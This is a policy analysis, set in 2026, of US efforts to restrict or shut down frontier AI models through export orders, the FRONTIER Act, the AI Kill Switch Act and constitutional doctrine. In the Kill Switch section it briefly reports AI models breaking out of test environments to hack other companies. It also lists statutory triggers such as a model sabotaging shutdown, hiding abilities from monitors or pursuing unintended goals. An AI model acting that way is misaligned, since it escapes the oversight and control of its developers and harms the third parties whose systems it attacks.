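Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued daily. On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he had considered "diversion risks" and listed the approved organizations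 in an annex. Foreign nationals working for those organizations or for Anthropic also no longer needed a license for Mythos 5, but Fable remained offline.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable's users regained access on July 1. Accounts of the episode's length differ, with Rasser counting 18 days and the Atlantic Council 19. The license requirement lasted 18 days, but Fable's customers were without the model for 19, according to the company's notices.

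Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for forbidden requests, to catch the technique in the Amazon report. The company said the classifier blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but acknowledged that Fable would now also refuse more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that finding applied to the old safeguards too, it is hard to see what emergency had justified shutting the model down, though only Anthropic has published an account of CAISI's view.

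In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved American organizations. Anthropic also listed commitments to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, provide staff to help the government's testers, and supply computing power for their research.

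Some of these commitments continued work that Anthropic had been doing for nearly two years. But Executive Order 14409 had made early access before release voluntary, and Anthropic committed to it while negotiating to get its product back. The promises look like the conditions of a license, but no statute backs them. Nobody has published what would happen if Anthropic broke one, though Lutnick could presumably issue another order by letter.

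### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI received no letter, but the government asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly over the same kind of cybersecurity concerns. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 became partly available again, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" on social media. The group had about 20 organizations, according to Steptoe, with no public list and no way to apply.

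OpenAI complied with the request but said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default," as quoted in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Officials maintained that their approval had never been required, according to *Washington Clears GPT-5.6*, an exploringchatgpt newsletter that relays press reports of the talks.

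The officials were right about the law, and OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. But two weeks earlier it had watched a competitor lose its best product in one evening, and it had good reason to think that Commerce could find grounds for a second letter as easily as for the first.

Both companies asked for a repeatable process instead of private negotiation, and the framework due on August 1 was supposed to provide one. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and then declined to publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on October 13 that it was still not public. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether a participating developer could still share a model with foreign governments. Earlier press reports suggested that CAISI and the National Security Agency would play a large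 role in setting the standards.

A secret framework might still work for the five or so companies that need it, if they have all read it. But a newcomer can't use it to decide whether its next model will need clearance, and outsiders can't check whether officials are holding rival companies to the same standard.

### Whether "de facto licensing" is accurate

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and used to work in the Trump administration, argued when Trump signed the order in early June that its voluntary program would be "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." By June 26, writing in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he thought events had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a license.

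Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made the case at greatest length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He conceded that no single step created a licensing regime but argued that the steps together did, because the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public may have it. He worried about how a president might use this power. For example, officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart.

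The answers to the five questions are more mixed. If the June 12 letter was valid, providing two named models to foreigners without permission was unlawful for 18 days. Releasing any other model was lawful throughout, for every developer. The evidence for a general requirement is one order and one request, two weeks apart. No legal requirement remained once Lutnick lifted the controls, although he wrote at the time that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5."

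No developer held an authorization, either. In a real licensing system, a developer that passes review gets an authorization it can rely on, and an agency has to justify taking it away. After July 8, OpenAI had a go-ahead that Axios had reported, and after June 30, Anthropic had a letter saying it no longer needed a license. Neither is an authorization that the government would have to suspend before imposing a new requirement.

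Under the regulation, the commerce secretary can act only if he finds an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, and he made that finding without explaining it. He can act against a developer that has broken no rule, which the 2024 Senate bill would not have allowed after its review period ended. He can also act faster than any bill or draft bill since 2023 would have allowed. He doesn't have to hold a hearing first, and it is uncertain whether the developer could go to court afterward.

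In the test case, Commerce could send a letter on the day the researchers published. If the developer could not separate foreigners from Americans, it would have to turn off its service that night. It would then argue about the severity of the flaw in private meetings. American employees could keep using the model internally, because an export rule would not cover that use. If the developer had published the weights in January, the letter might have no effect, because the export regulations generally exempt software that is already widely available. A company that wanted to stay outside Lutnick's authority would therefore have a reason to release its weights, even though a government worried about cyberattacks should want it to withhold them.

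"De facto licensing" fairly describes what OpenAI and Anthropic faced in June and July 2026, because neither could sensibly launch its best model without asking the government first. They had the burdens of a license but not the protection that comes with holding one. The term is misleading about the law, however, and too little is public to call the arrangement a "system."

### What the critics would put in its place

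All of these critics accept that the government may need to stop a model. Conner conceded that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The critics disagree mostly about what should happen before such an order and how large a regulatory system to build.

The Atlantic Council's proposal would add the least to existing institutions. It would have Commerce publish criteria for restricting a deployed model, including how severe a flaw must be, how much notice the company gets and how it can appeal. CAISI would evaluate models, and the export bureau could enforce a restriction only after CAISI issued a written finding. To issue an emergency order, officials would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with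 new evidence.

These rules are sensible but have one serious flaw. If officials have to show ongoing harm, they cannot act on a demonstration that harm is possible, which is all anyone had in June and all the researchers have in the test case. With a biological weapon, waiting for ongoing harm would mean acting far too late. The 30-day limit would have changed little for Fable, which was back in 19 days. Publishing the criteria would probably have mattered more, since Anthropic and the officials could then have argued about whether the Amazon findings met them. The council itself saw another risk, that companies will tell CAISI less if their disclosures can lead to a shutdown.

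As a quicker fix, Mayer Brown suggested that the export bureau identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control covering every model that has them. Commerce could do this under an existing temporary classification, without waiting for Congress. All developers would then know which models were covered, though it would still be unclear whether hosted access is an export.

Rasser wants a new statutory agency to review the security of frontier models, with emergency powers designed for that work and remedies short of a shutdown. He would also include safeguards against capture, adequate funding, and a way for allied countries to recognize each other's reviews. Critics usually object that industry would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that what happened in June was worse, because Anthropic's product was taken off the market after an unvalidated claim by Amazon. Amazon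 invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, and develops its own models. He has a point, but an agency would also depend on outsiders' reports and would need enough staff to check them within hours rather than weeks.

Conner asks Congress to hold hearings and then create a power to restrict a model temporarily. Officials would have to disclose what they had done, companies could go to court, and Congress might be able to override the decision. He would apply these limits whichever law the government used, so officials could not avoid them by turning to export controls again. He names two bills introduced that summer, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

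## Bills of 2026 that would stop a model without licensing it

Critics of the June order wanted Congress to specify in law when the government may stop a model. On July 23, House members introduced two bills to do this. Each would let a cabinet secretary shut down a frontier model even if its developer had never needed a license. By the fall, senators and other House members were working on proposals for similar powers.

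### What the states already require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

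A developer that publishes and reports what these laws require can release a model without waiting for official approval. State legislators considered stronger bills, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's comparison of state and foreign rules through June 2026, found that the most demanding ones failed. The bills that passed mostly required practices similar to those companies already followed.

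New York also requires large developers to register. Registration would be close to a license only if officials could refuse it, or withdraw it when a model proved dangerous.

### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in early June. Its first title covers frontier AI. The rest covers topics ranging from worker training to international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

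The frontier title relied on audits and reporting by developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It would also have blocked state AI laws for three years, and most of the criticism was about trading state laws for these federal requirements. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it did "not justify preempting states' ability to pass their own AI safeguards" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought the preemption would make it do more harm than good.

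Obernolte and Trahan then turned the frontier part into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and introduced it in the House with four cosponsors. It shortened the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, as the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes. It also narrowed the preemption. The bill would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports, but would still let them pass laws to protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. The new preemption has no end date.

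### Files, registration and licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act's duties increase with a developer's size. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report critical incidents and publish a report on each new model no later than its release. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to follow a published safety framework and hire an auditor every year. It would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models every three months.

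Large developers would also have to register. Section 4(k) forbids them to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, which mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. This registration would probably count as a license under the Administrative Procedure Act's broad definition, but the bill gives officials no power to refuse a complete statement or to withdraw a registration because a model is dangerous. A company that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is a small sum for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI.

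The preemption clause would also probably prevent a state from turning its registry into a license. The requirements it covers include any rule that a developer obtain "registration, accreditation, or other approval" as a condition of releasing a model, if the rule relates to reducing catastrophic risks.

The bill does create one license that officials could revoke, but it would go to auditors. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would assess whether the company's precautions are enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks.

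Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's license on any of several findings. One is that models it had verified turned out not to meet that standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. A verifier could therefore lose its license because a model proved too risky, while the model stayed on the market. The bill requires a developer to describe how it will respond to a verifier's advice, but does not clearly require it to follow that advice.

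A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the verifiers. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the position exists only because of one line in the bill's definitions. The Under Secretary could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computing power.

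### Commerce's emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk." This power would apply to every frontier developer, including a startup with no revenue.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve one of the following:

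- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," so a risk can qualify even if the disaster itself is not imminent. A model with a material chance of helping terrorists next year arguably poses a present risk today, and the Secretary could use that reading to act early. A developer would answer that Congress must have meant something by "imminent."

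A developer might also argue that rival models give the same help, as Anthropic did in June. The bill makes that defense harder because its definition excludes publicly accessible information only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model," which means information from other chatbots doesn't qualify. The developer could still say that help anyone can get from a competitor is publicly available and so outside the definition.

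In an emergency, the Secretary would start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too urgent. The order would take effect on delivery and lapse after 45 days at most. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it, but the Secretary could choose the hearing officer.

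A final order would require a full written finding. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. Violating either kind of order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison.

The order could shut a model down completely, apply only to certain users or uses, or depend on whether the developer had installed a particular safeguard. It would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted. Anthropic had to work that out in negotiations in June.

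Court review is the weakest protection for developers. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a company could lose its best product for 45 days and never get a ruling on whether the order was justified. The Secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, but a single order could last more than twice as long as the June shutdown.

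In return, developers would get some protection from improvised orders. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. An order that relied on another law for that purpose would be unenforceable. The rule seems aimed at orders like the June 12 export order, but officials could try to avoid it by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

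In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill's referral to two House committees as the latest action. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, had wanted a committee to take it up that month and add language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### The AI Kill Switch Act

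Subramanyam's proposal responded to an attack in July, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack also drew attention to the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced that bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Lieu said the government needed "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models," as quoted in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news story on his office's website.

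The bill has two parts. The first would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, as Russell had proposed in 2023. Each company would have to keep the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off particular users and shut the system down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment. It would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving a hospital that depends on the model to a backup.

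The second part would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to use those controls. The Secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and would have to determine that a "covered incident has occurred." There are four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
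- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over any AI system "that can cause catastrophic harm." The bill's text is narrower in one way, because the Secretary cannot act against a system that could cause a catastrophe but has not yet had an incident. But it is much broader in another, because three of the four triggers require no harm. An AI agent that deletes the wrong files, for example, might count as pursuing an unintended goal. In such a case, the limit on the Secretary is that the response must be proportionate to the incident.

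The bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," and Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, later described models that had broken out of test environments to hack other companies. OpenAI could have argued that its models were still being tested. The government would have had a good reply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which another company's servers are not. The draft is dated July 13, ten days before the bill was introduced, which may explain why it fits the attack poorly.

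An order under this bill would have no time limit. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, which is faster access to a court than the FRONTIER Act offers. If the company lost, the model could stay off indefinitely. The bill does not say what the company must do to get the order lifted.

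While the order was in force, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its records of what the system had done. It would also have to tell users how the order affected them. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum, though only after notice and a hearing.

The bill covers a system if training it used more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices. It applies only if the company offers the system through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular model, the developer of a new model would not be covered at first, because the model would have no earnings from the previous year. Congress probably did not intend that, and the Secretary would have to update the definitions every year. A company that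 only published weights would probably be exempt however much it earned.

### The Senate talks and the November proposals

In September, three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block a model before release: Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

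The negotiators were still arguing about who would test the models and how much power the government would have. If a developer had to wait for the test results, the plan would resemble the Romney group's 90-day review. If the developer could release its model before officials decided, they might have to stop a model already in use, but the reported terms mention only blocking a release. The draft would also override state laws.

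*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined a coalition of groups in writing to Senate leaders. They asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that states could build on, but not for a license.

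On November 19, Trahan proposed revising the FRONTIER Act to let officials order the correction of a specific fault without trying to shut a model down. An emergency order under the July text can already depend on a particular safeguard, so a correction order would add little if the Secretary still had to find an imminent catastrophic risk. With a lower standard, officials could require a repair when a developer ignores verifiers' advice.

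The same day, Jacobs released an outline of the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, and states could adopt stronger protections. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." That sounds narrower than the FRONTIER Act's "present or impending" risk, but the final wording will matter more than the announcement.

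California was considering a shutdown power of its own. The state released recommendations on November 18 that call for baseline safety standards, and Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counts them among the proposals that would allow emergency shutdowns. The July version of the FRONTIER Act might allow a state shutdown power, because its preemption clause covers disclosure, auditing and incident reporting but does not mention shutdowns.

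Beyer said the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still seeking advice on the text and working with the relevant committees. They have little time, since that bill, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act will all lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### What a stop order can replace

A well-written stop order can do most of what people want from suspending a license. It can take a model offline the same day, before any hearing, and apply to a developer that has broken no rule. The FRONTIER Act's order could also halt training and internal use, which suspending a deployment-only license would not.

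The two differ more in who has to act next. After a suspension, the developer has to get its license back. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has to keep justifying the order, and if the department does nothing, the order lapses and the model can return. This protects a developer from an official who has lost interest in the case, but it also means a dangerous model could return because an understaffed office missed a deadline. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would work more like a suspension, since it would last until someone lifted it.

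Officials would also need to know enough about a model to act quickly. A licensing agency would already have the developer's application and test results. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have no such file and might first hear of a problem from the company's incident report, due 15 days after the company learned of it. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce much more information about the largest companies, because it could read their verifiers' unredacted reports. For a small frontier developer, Commerce might have little beyond a published report on the model.

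A stop order is weakest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. A licensing agency would automatically be able to examine the model before publication. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could block the release only after learning of a danger, but the developer could publish its report on the model on the same day as the weights.

The main argument for stop orders is that they affect only models that officials have found dangerous. Under licensing, every developer that needs a license has to wait for one, even if its model turns out to be harmless, and a slow agency delays all of them. If dangerous models are rare and officials can spot them in time, stop orders provide most of the protection of licensing with much less burden on developers. The argument is weaker for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the first clear evidence of danger may be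 an attack.

Stop orders can also give officials less leverage over companies than licensing does. An official who decides on every release can delay a product and ask for something in return. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to send Congress written grounds for an order within three days. But a vague emergency power gives officials leverage too. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 without receiving any order. How much stop orders reduce leverage depends on how precisely Congress defines the danger and how soon a court can check the finding.

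*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the government should do the auditing until a private market for it develops, and should keep the authority to act afterward. This would give officials some of the knowledge a licensing agency has without requiring permission for every release.

### The test case under both bills

If the researchers in the test case published a way around the model's safeguards on June 10, Homeland Security probably could not act under the AI Kill Switch Act. Most of the bill's triggers concern a system acting against its developer's wishes, whereas the researchers would have shown that people can misuse the model. The government might argue that a model helping an attacker is pursuing a goal its developer never intended. Even if that argument succeeded, the demonstration would probably count as red-teaming,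 which the bill excludes.

If an attacker used the method in August and caused $100 million in damage, the Secretary would have a much stronger case and could order a shutdown that day. The Secretary could instead issue a narrower order, such as one requiring the company to suspend accounts that showed the same pattern of use, but either order would come after the attack.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act in June. The demonstration would not count as a critical safety incident, because nobody has stolen the weights or been harmed, and the model has not escaped control or deceived its developer. The developer would not have to report it within 72 hours. If the developer was in the very large tier, its verifier would have seven days to report after concluding that its earlier assessment no longer held. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have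 to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The two sides would then argue about whether the model could contribute to an attack large enough to count as catastrophic under the bill. If the Secretary thought so and issued a provisional order on June 10, the developer could ask for a hearing by June 20 and would get a decision by July 20. Without a final order, the restriction would end by July 25. A final order issued that day would last until October 23. The developer could then sue, but the model would stay restricted unless the court intervened.

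The Secretary could limit the order to requests related to hacking and leave the rest of the service running. A repair might still take time to reach users, because an order covers modified versions of the model unless it says otherwise. A developer that retrained the model would have to show that the new version met the conditions for lifting the order, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

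If the Secretary concluded that the flaw was real but fell short of a catastrophic risk, the July bill would offer no way to compel a repair. If Trahan's correction orders required a less serious finding, the Secretary could use one to make the developer fix the flaw while customers kept using the model.

If the developer had published the weights in January, a FRONTIER Act order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helped them violate it. The order might cover a website that kept distributing the model on the developer's behalf, but it would not cover a stranger who had downloaded a copy in February and was running it alone.

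## Constitutional limits on refusing or suspending an AI license

If Congress passed any of these licensing or shutdown plans, a developer that lost the right to release a model would probably sue. It could argue that the government had restricted speech, acted without a fair hearing, or used a power that Congress never gave it. No court has decided these questions for an AI license. The nearest precedents involve encryption software, movies, driver's licenses, a horse trainer, and a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

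### Whether a license restrains speech

A prior restraint is a government bar on speech before it occurs, rather than a punishment afterward. Courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

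Judges have occasionally let the government block publication. In 1979, a federal judge stopped The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

A licensing rule can also be a prior restraint if it makes people wait for an official's permission to speak. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) call this an administrative prior restraint and conclude that courts will accept one with the right safeguards. Scher works at MIRI, which favors strict controls on advanced AI. A court would first have to decide whether releasing a model counts as speech.

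### Bernstein and Junger

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it, but the State Department treated the program as a munition that needed an export license. Bernstein sued, and a federal district court in California ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

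During the case, the government moved most encryption software to the Export Administration Regulations, which Lutnick used against Anthropic in 2026. The case became *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license, and that applicants had no firm deadline for a final answer and could not go to court.

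Later that year the Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, and the case went back to the district court. That court dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the disputed rules against Bernstein. Mark and Scher are right that the decision binds no court, though their statement that the government withdrew the case is not quite accurate.

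In *Junger v. Daley*, Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online for a course, challenged the federal export rules that restricted him from doing so. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also held that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court did not decide whether the export rules passed that test, and sent the case back because the rules had changed.

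Under the Bernstein panel's reasoning, an AI licensing scheme that gives officials too much discretion would be unconstitutional however dangerous the software is, while under Junger a serious enough danger could justify the restriction. Later courts have mostly sided with the government. Mark and Scher cite rulings that upheld restrictions on software for making untraceable guns, and conclude that judges cared more about what the software did than about whether it was speech.

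### Algorithms, weights, answers and access

Mark and Scher divide an AI system into parts and reach a different answer for each:

- The First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model. People write them in readable languages such as Python, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. A university researcher would have a stronger claim than a company.
- It probably does not protect the weights. Nobody uses trillions of numbers to tell another person something, and the numbers serve as instructions to a machine.
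- It probably protects a model's answers as the speech of the person using the model. The model has no speech rights of its own.
- If the First Amendment applies, a license to publish a model or offer access to it would be an administrative prior restraint, which Congress could make lawful by including safeguards.

On this analysis, a license to train a model would be fairly safe from constitutional challenge, because it controls running an algorithm on a large number of chips and leaves the developer free to publish the algorithm. A license to publish weights would be too, if courts agree that weights are not speech. Mark and Scher argue that they are not, comparing weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect. But the Bernstein panel expressly left open whether object code is protected, because Snuffle did not involve any, so the comparison is weaker than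 they suggest.

The strongest reply is that a language model's function cannot be separated from its expression. Mark and Scher acknowledge that critics would argue its function is to produce language. A law against selling records without official approval would restrict music, even though nobody reads a record's grooves. The First Amendment also protects people's right to receive speech, even foreign propaganda. Suspending a hosted model because a few users might ask for help with hacking stops every user from asking it about anything, including politics.

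A license also gives officials a way to influence what models say. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how Chinese regulators began with a registry of algorithms and later withheld approval until a model's answers fit "core socialist values." Loesel fears that an American agency could start by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons and end by asking a developer why its model disagrees with federal policy.

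Mark and Scher argue that blocking instructions for a biological weapon is closer to controlling conduct than to censoring opinions. They admit that the line is hard to draw, partly because safety training can change a model's political leanings as a side effect. If a court decided that the license depended on the content of the model's answers, the licensing rule would have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A rule that ignored content would need only a substantial connection to an important government interest.

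The government would have a good precedent even under strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to teach peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. By that reasoning, officials might not have to wait for an attack before restricting a model that helps people make biological weapons.

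The reply is therefore most convincing against a broad license or order. In the test case, the government could probably defend an order that blocked requests for help with cyberattacks. It would have more trouble defending a shutdown of the whole service if a filter would have worked. Altman's 2023 suggestion to require a license for models that can influence people's beliefs is especially vulnerable, because much protected speech is meant to influence beliefs.

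### The safeguards from Freedman v. Maryland

If courts did treat an AI license as a restraint on speech, Congress would have to include protections that the Supreme Court first required for movies. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Court overturned the conviction of a Baltimore theater owner who had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors, even though they conceded that they would have approved it. The Court said that a censorship board must go to court to stop a film and carry the burden of proof there, that it can hold up the film only briefly before a judge rules, and that the judge must rule promptly.

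Later cases require clear written standards, so that officials cannot refuse a license on a whim. But the Court has been more lenient in some areas. In a 1990 case about licenses for adult businesses, the lead opinion would have let a city wait for a rejected applicant to sue. In 2002, the Court held that a city did not need Freedman's safeguards to require permits for large events in its parks, because the rule did not depend on what people said there. An AI agency would argue that its license is like a park permit, but that argument would be hard to maintain if its examiners decided by reading a model's answers.

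The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would be at serious risk under these rules. Its judges would score an applicant's reputation, but the bill sets no passing score, and the agency could miss its 60-day deadline. The Romney group's bill is at less risk because a release would be lawful by default, but it provides an appeal only to the commerce secretary.

The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the Secretary of Commerce. Its exception for constitutional claims would let a developer raise its free speech argument right away. The June 12 export letter had no explanation or end date, and would be hard to defend if a court applied Freedman.

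These safeguards would also make it harder to block a dangerous model. An agency might have to prove in court within weeks that a model is dangerous, using tests that even Amodei has called unreliable. If it could not, the developer would be free to publish the weights.

### Suspension before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law." A license counts as property if its holder can lose it only for reasons set by law. An applicant has a weaker claim, so refusing a first license generally requires less process than suspending an existing one.

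The leading case on suspension is *Bell v. Burson* (1971). After an accident, Georgia suspended an uninsured driver's license without first considering fault, unless the driver posted security for the damages. The Supreme Court held that the state had to give the driver a hearing on whether he might be liable before suspending his license. A developer whose license depended on its conduct could ask for a similar hearing before a suspension.

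Courts allow the government to act before a hearing when waiting would be dangerous. In 1908, the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled poultry from a cold storage company and leave the owner to sue afterward. In 1979, it let Massachusetts suspend the license of a driver who refused a breath test, partly because he could get a hearing immediately afterward. Since 1976, courts have decided such cases by weighing the importance of what the person would lose, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of more procedure.

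Mark and Scher expect courts to allow suspension before a hearing if a model poses an imminent danger. They are probably right about a model that is helping someone prepare an attack, but this is less certain in the test case, where the developer disputes the severity of the flaw and might be able to show within a day that the researchers are wrong. Even a short exchange of documents before the order would reduce the risk of a mistake, and an agency would have to explain why it could not wait for one.

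The Constitution sets no fixed deadline for the hearing that follows a suspension. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on one of his horses. The Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him without a prior hearing, but ruled against the state because its law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterward. The trainer could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he was at fault. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed up to 90 days for a hearing and a decision after regulators suspended a bank official who was under criminal indictment. The indictment mattered because it meant a grand jury had already found probable cause.

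By that measure, the FRONTIER Act's 30 days between a request for a hearing and the Secretary's decision would probably be acceptable. The AI Kill Switch Act is more open to challenge because it provides no agency hearing.

Mark and Scher also recommend that AI licenses expire regularly, so that no developer has an indefinite right to one. Expiration would help less than they suggest unless Congress also changed the general rule that keeps an old license in force while a timely renewal application is pending.

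### What the statute has to authorize

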